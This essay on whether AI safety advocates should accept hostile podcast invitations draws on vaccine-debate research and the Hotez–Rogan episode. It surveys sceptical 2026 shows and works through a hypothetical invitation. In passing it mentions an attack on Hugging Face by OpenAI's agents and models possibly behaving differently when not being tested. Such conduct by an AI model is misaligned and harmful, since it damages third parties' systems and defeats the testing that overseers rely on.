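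Participants first heard or read an interview with a denier. In one example, he said that nobody should have to take a vaccine unless it was 100% safe. Participants were then randomly assigned to get either no reply or a reply from a scientist who presented the facts, named the denier's trick (here, demanding a level of safety that no medicine can offer), or did both. Before and after the discussion, participants reported their attitudes and intentions, such as whether they would get vaccinated.

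The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. A scientist's reply reduced the damage by about half a standard deviation, so a typical person who heard one was less swayed by the denier than roughly 69% of those who heard none. Correcting the facts and naming the denier's rhetorical trick worked about equally well, and doing both was no better than doing one. The replies didn't backfire, even among American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines, and if anything helped those groups most.

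Having a scientist take part limited the damage, but in most of the experiments the discussion still left people less favourable to the scientific position than before. Schmid and Betsch therefore made an exception for cases where a refusal would cancel the discussion. Suppose an episode would do 10 units of damage without a scientist and 3 with one. Refusing is then better only if it has more than a 70% chance of stopping the episode.

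Advocates can't directly apply these results to AI. A doctor can cite decades of safety records, but experts disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, and no record can settle it. A safety researcher who treated LeCun as a denier would misrepresent the state of the debate. A sceptic could also turn the method against some advocates. Yampolskiy wants a guarantee that superintelligence will stay safe forever, which sounds a lot like demanding a vaccine that is 100% safe. He usually replies that the stakes are higher, but listeners still have to judge that for themselves.

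The setting was also more favorable to the scientist than a hostile podcast would be. The scientist spoke after the denier and without interruption. A podcast host can interrupt, edit the recording and add closing remarks, and regular listeners already trust the host. Participants answered immediately, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted. The lack of a backfire effect is the result most likely to apply to podcasts, because it concerns how doubtful people react to hearing the other side.

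### Why Peter Hotez wouldn't debate

In June 2023, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, told Rogan that routine vaccinations cause autism. The vaccine scientist Peter Hotez criticised the episode on Twitter. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Offers $100,000 to Leading Vaccine Researcher to Debate RFK Jr* reports that Rogan then offered $100,000 if Hotez would debate Kennedy on the show, and that Elon Musk said Hotez was afraid to.

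Peter Hotez refused to debate RFK Jr. In remarks quoted by Grabien's *Peter Hotez Says He Refused to Debate RFK Jr*, he said he thought the aim was to help Kennedy's campaign by showing him with a serious scientist. He also thought a debate would give other scientists the wrong idea, because scientists settle questions through peer-reviewed papers. The Daily Beast's *Here’s Why Legitimate Scientists Should Debate RFK Jr* argued that he should accept and expose Kennedy as a crank.

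Hotez's refusal to debate also led to harassment, threats and public confrontations within two weeks, according to NPR's *Nobel Prize-nominated infectious disease doc targeted by anti-vaccine groups after refusing debate* (2023). Kennedy's interview was already out, so the refusal didn't keep him off the show. Kennedy became health secretary in February 2025, and nobody can know whether a debate would have made that less likely.

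Hotez had been on Rogan's show before, and he told an interviewer that he had offered to return to discuss vaccine misinformation without Kennedy. In Mediaite's *Peter Hotez Pushes Back at Joe Rogan and Elon Musk’s Vaccine Debate*, he says he didn't want to turn it into the Jerry Springer Show. An AI safety advocate who dislikes a proposed format can make a similar counter-offer.

Hotez also had a better reason to refuse a debate than most AI guests would. Debating Kennedy would have made a settled question look open. The risk of extinction from AI is an open question, so LeCun gains no false respectability from debating it. But a scientist who goes on The Diary of a CEO still makes the show look more serious, which helps the next guest who makes a false claim about chemotherapy.

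### What a guest would face in 2026

Ed Zitron's podcast Better Offline is for people who think the AI industry depends on hype. In *Cal Newport on Mythos and Anthropomorphization* (2026), Zitron and the computer scientist Cal Newport discussed Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. They complained that companies advertise abilities their products don't have yet, and that journalists frighten people without telling them what to do. Zitron has also asked on the podcast how many years must pass without industries crumbling before people stop calling the upheaval imminent.

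A guest who is asked what would change her mind should answer with a date. Kokotajlo, for example, could say that he thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not, and that he will have been too confident if there hasn't been one by then. A guest who can't name anything that would change her mind gives Zitron's listeners good reason to ignore her.

Newport's more technical objection was that coding tools do well because language models are good with text, and that most other work on a computer is much harder for them. A guest could accept all of that and still defend Kokotajlo's account, in which the danger starts with automated AI research, much of which is writing code.

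The guest would also have to deal with the cult accusation. Karpf writes in *Here lies humanity dead by fancy* that Yudkowsky's intellectual circle isn't exactly a cult but is "not not a cult". She can respond by pointing to Hinton and Bengio, who became worried after long careers outside that circle. Karpf also complains that the book by Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't properly define intelligence. She can avoid that problem by listing what she expects AI systems to be able to do.

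The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who host *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, criticise the industry from the left. The notes to their episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) complain that leading Democrats responded to voters' rejection of AI by moving closer to technology companies and "AI safety" "grifters". A safety advocate on the show should say who pays her before the hosts ask. She might find some common ground with them on data centres, since anyone who wants to stop companies training larger models has reason to limit data centre construction.

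Quillette, a magazine that often criticises the left, would ask different questions. In October 2026 its founder, Claire Lehmann, interviewed Jerry Kaplan, who got his doctorate in AI in 1979 and teaches at Stanford. She began by mentioning "hysteria" in the media. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan called the public debate a "clown show" and dismissed the idea that machines will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up.

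A safety advocate could agree with him about that story, because the extinction argument doesn't depend on a machine being conscious or resentful. Lehmann's remark that these fears owe more to science fiction than engineering is harder to answer in the abstract. The best reply is probably a real event, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Kaplan compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says agents are different. A guest could start there and ask what happens as the agents improve.

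In spring 2023, Yudkowsky talked for over two hours with Ross Scott, who makes videos about computer games as Accursed Farms. Scott was more doubtful than hostile. He felt that AI only imitated intelligence and so wasn't dangerous. In *Linkpost for Accursed Farms Discussion Debate with AI Expert*, a viewer who follows Yudkowsky's interviews thought the conversation "didn't go so well". Yudkowsky spent most of the time asking what lay behind Scott's intuition, and the viewer still wasn't sure of the answer by the end.

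This was much the same method that had failed with Fridman a few weeks earlier. The viewer guessed that Yudkowsky went on the show to learn how to talk to a different audience. That is a sensible aim, but he could have asked Scott for his views before recording.

### One invitation, worked through

Suppose Maya tests AI models for dangerous abilities at a small non-profit, and two of her colleagues brief Republican senators. A technology podcaster who calls AI risk a religion for rich nerds invites her on for a 90-minute interview.

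His episodes get about 300,000 plays. If people listen to 12% of the interview on average, as Trazzi found for his most popular episodes, they would spend about 3.2 million minutes listening in total. Most of that time would come from people who dislike AI companies and have never heard a safety researcher speak. Maya would struggle to reach them any other way.

The advocate listens to the host's last few interviews with people he disagreed with. Under the 2023 post's advice, she would refuse because he has already treated AI risk as a joke, but hosts who mock people in their absence are sometimes fair to them in person. She checks whether those guests got to finish their answers, whether he has ever corrected a mistake, and how his predictions about AI turned out. Luu checked Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, which anyone going on Zitron's podcast, Better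 Offline, should read first.

Few hosts will let a guest approve the edit, so Maya asks the host to publish the whole conversation and put any corrections in the episode notes. She tells him she will be recording too. If he cuts an answer misleadingly, she can post the full version the same day. Fewer people will see it than saw the clip, but her colleagues can send it to any senator's office that asks.

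The advocate focuses on one claim, that nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, so independent testers should examine the most capable models before companies use them. She knows this from her own work, and listeners can accept it without believing in superintelligence. It also meets Winga's rule that advocates should only make arguments other people can repeat. If the host asks whether she thinks AI could kill everyone, she should still tell him the truth. MIRI complains that many advocates give a weaker version in public than in private, and a host who caught her doing that would be right to object.

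In the worst likely clip, the host asks the advocate whether a chatbot is going to murder his children, and she laughs, hesitates and says, "Possibly." She practises an answer that starts with the condition: "If companies build something smarter than us before anyone can control it, it might." He may also try to get her to joke about the president, and she plans to say that politics isn't her field. If a bad clip got 2 million views of 20 seconds each, people would spend about 670,000 minutes watching it, a fifth of the time they spend on the interview. But the clip would reach many people who never hear the interview, perhaps including the senators' staff.

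Maya also considers whether someone else should go. MIRI has wanted other spokespeople for years because Yudkowsky's time and energy are limited. A programmer who used to share the host's doubts might do better with this audience, and a bad clip of the programmer wouldn't embarrass Maya's colleagues.

If a safety advocate can't find a sympathetic, prepared host, she should accept an invitation from another host, provided he agrees to publish the full conversation and her two colleagues don't object. If he wants her to debate someone who thinks AI is a demon, she can offer to come alone, as Peter Hotez did. If senators are about to vote on an AI bill, she should ask to record the following week.
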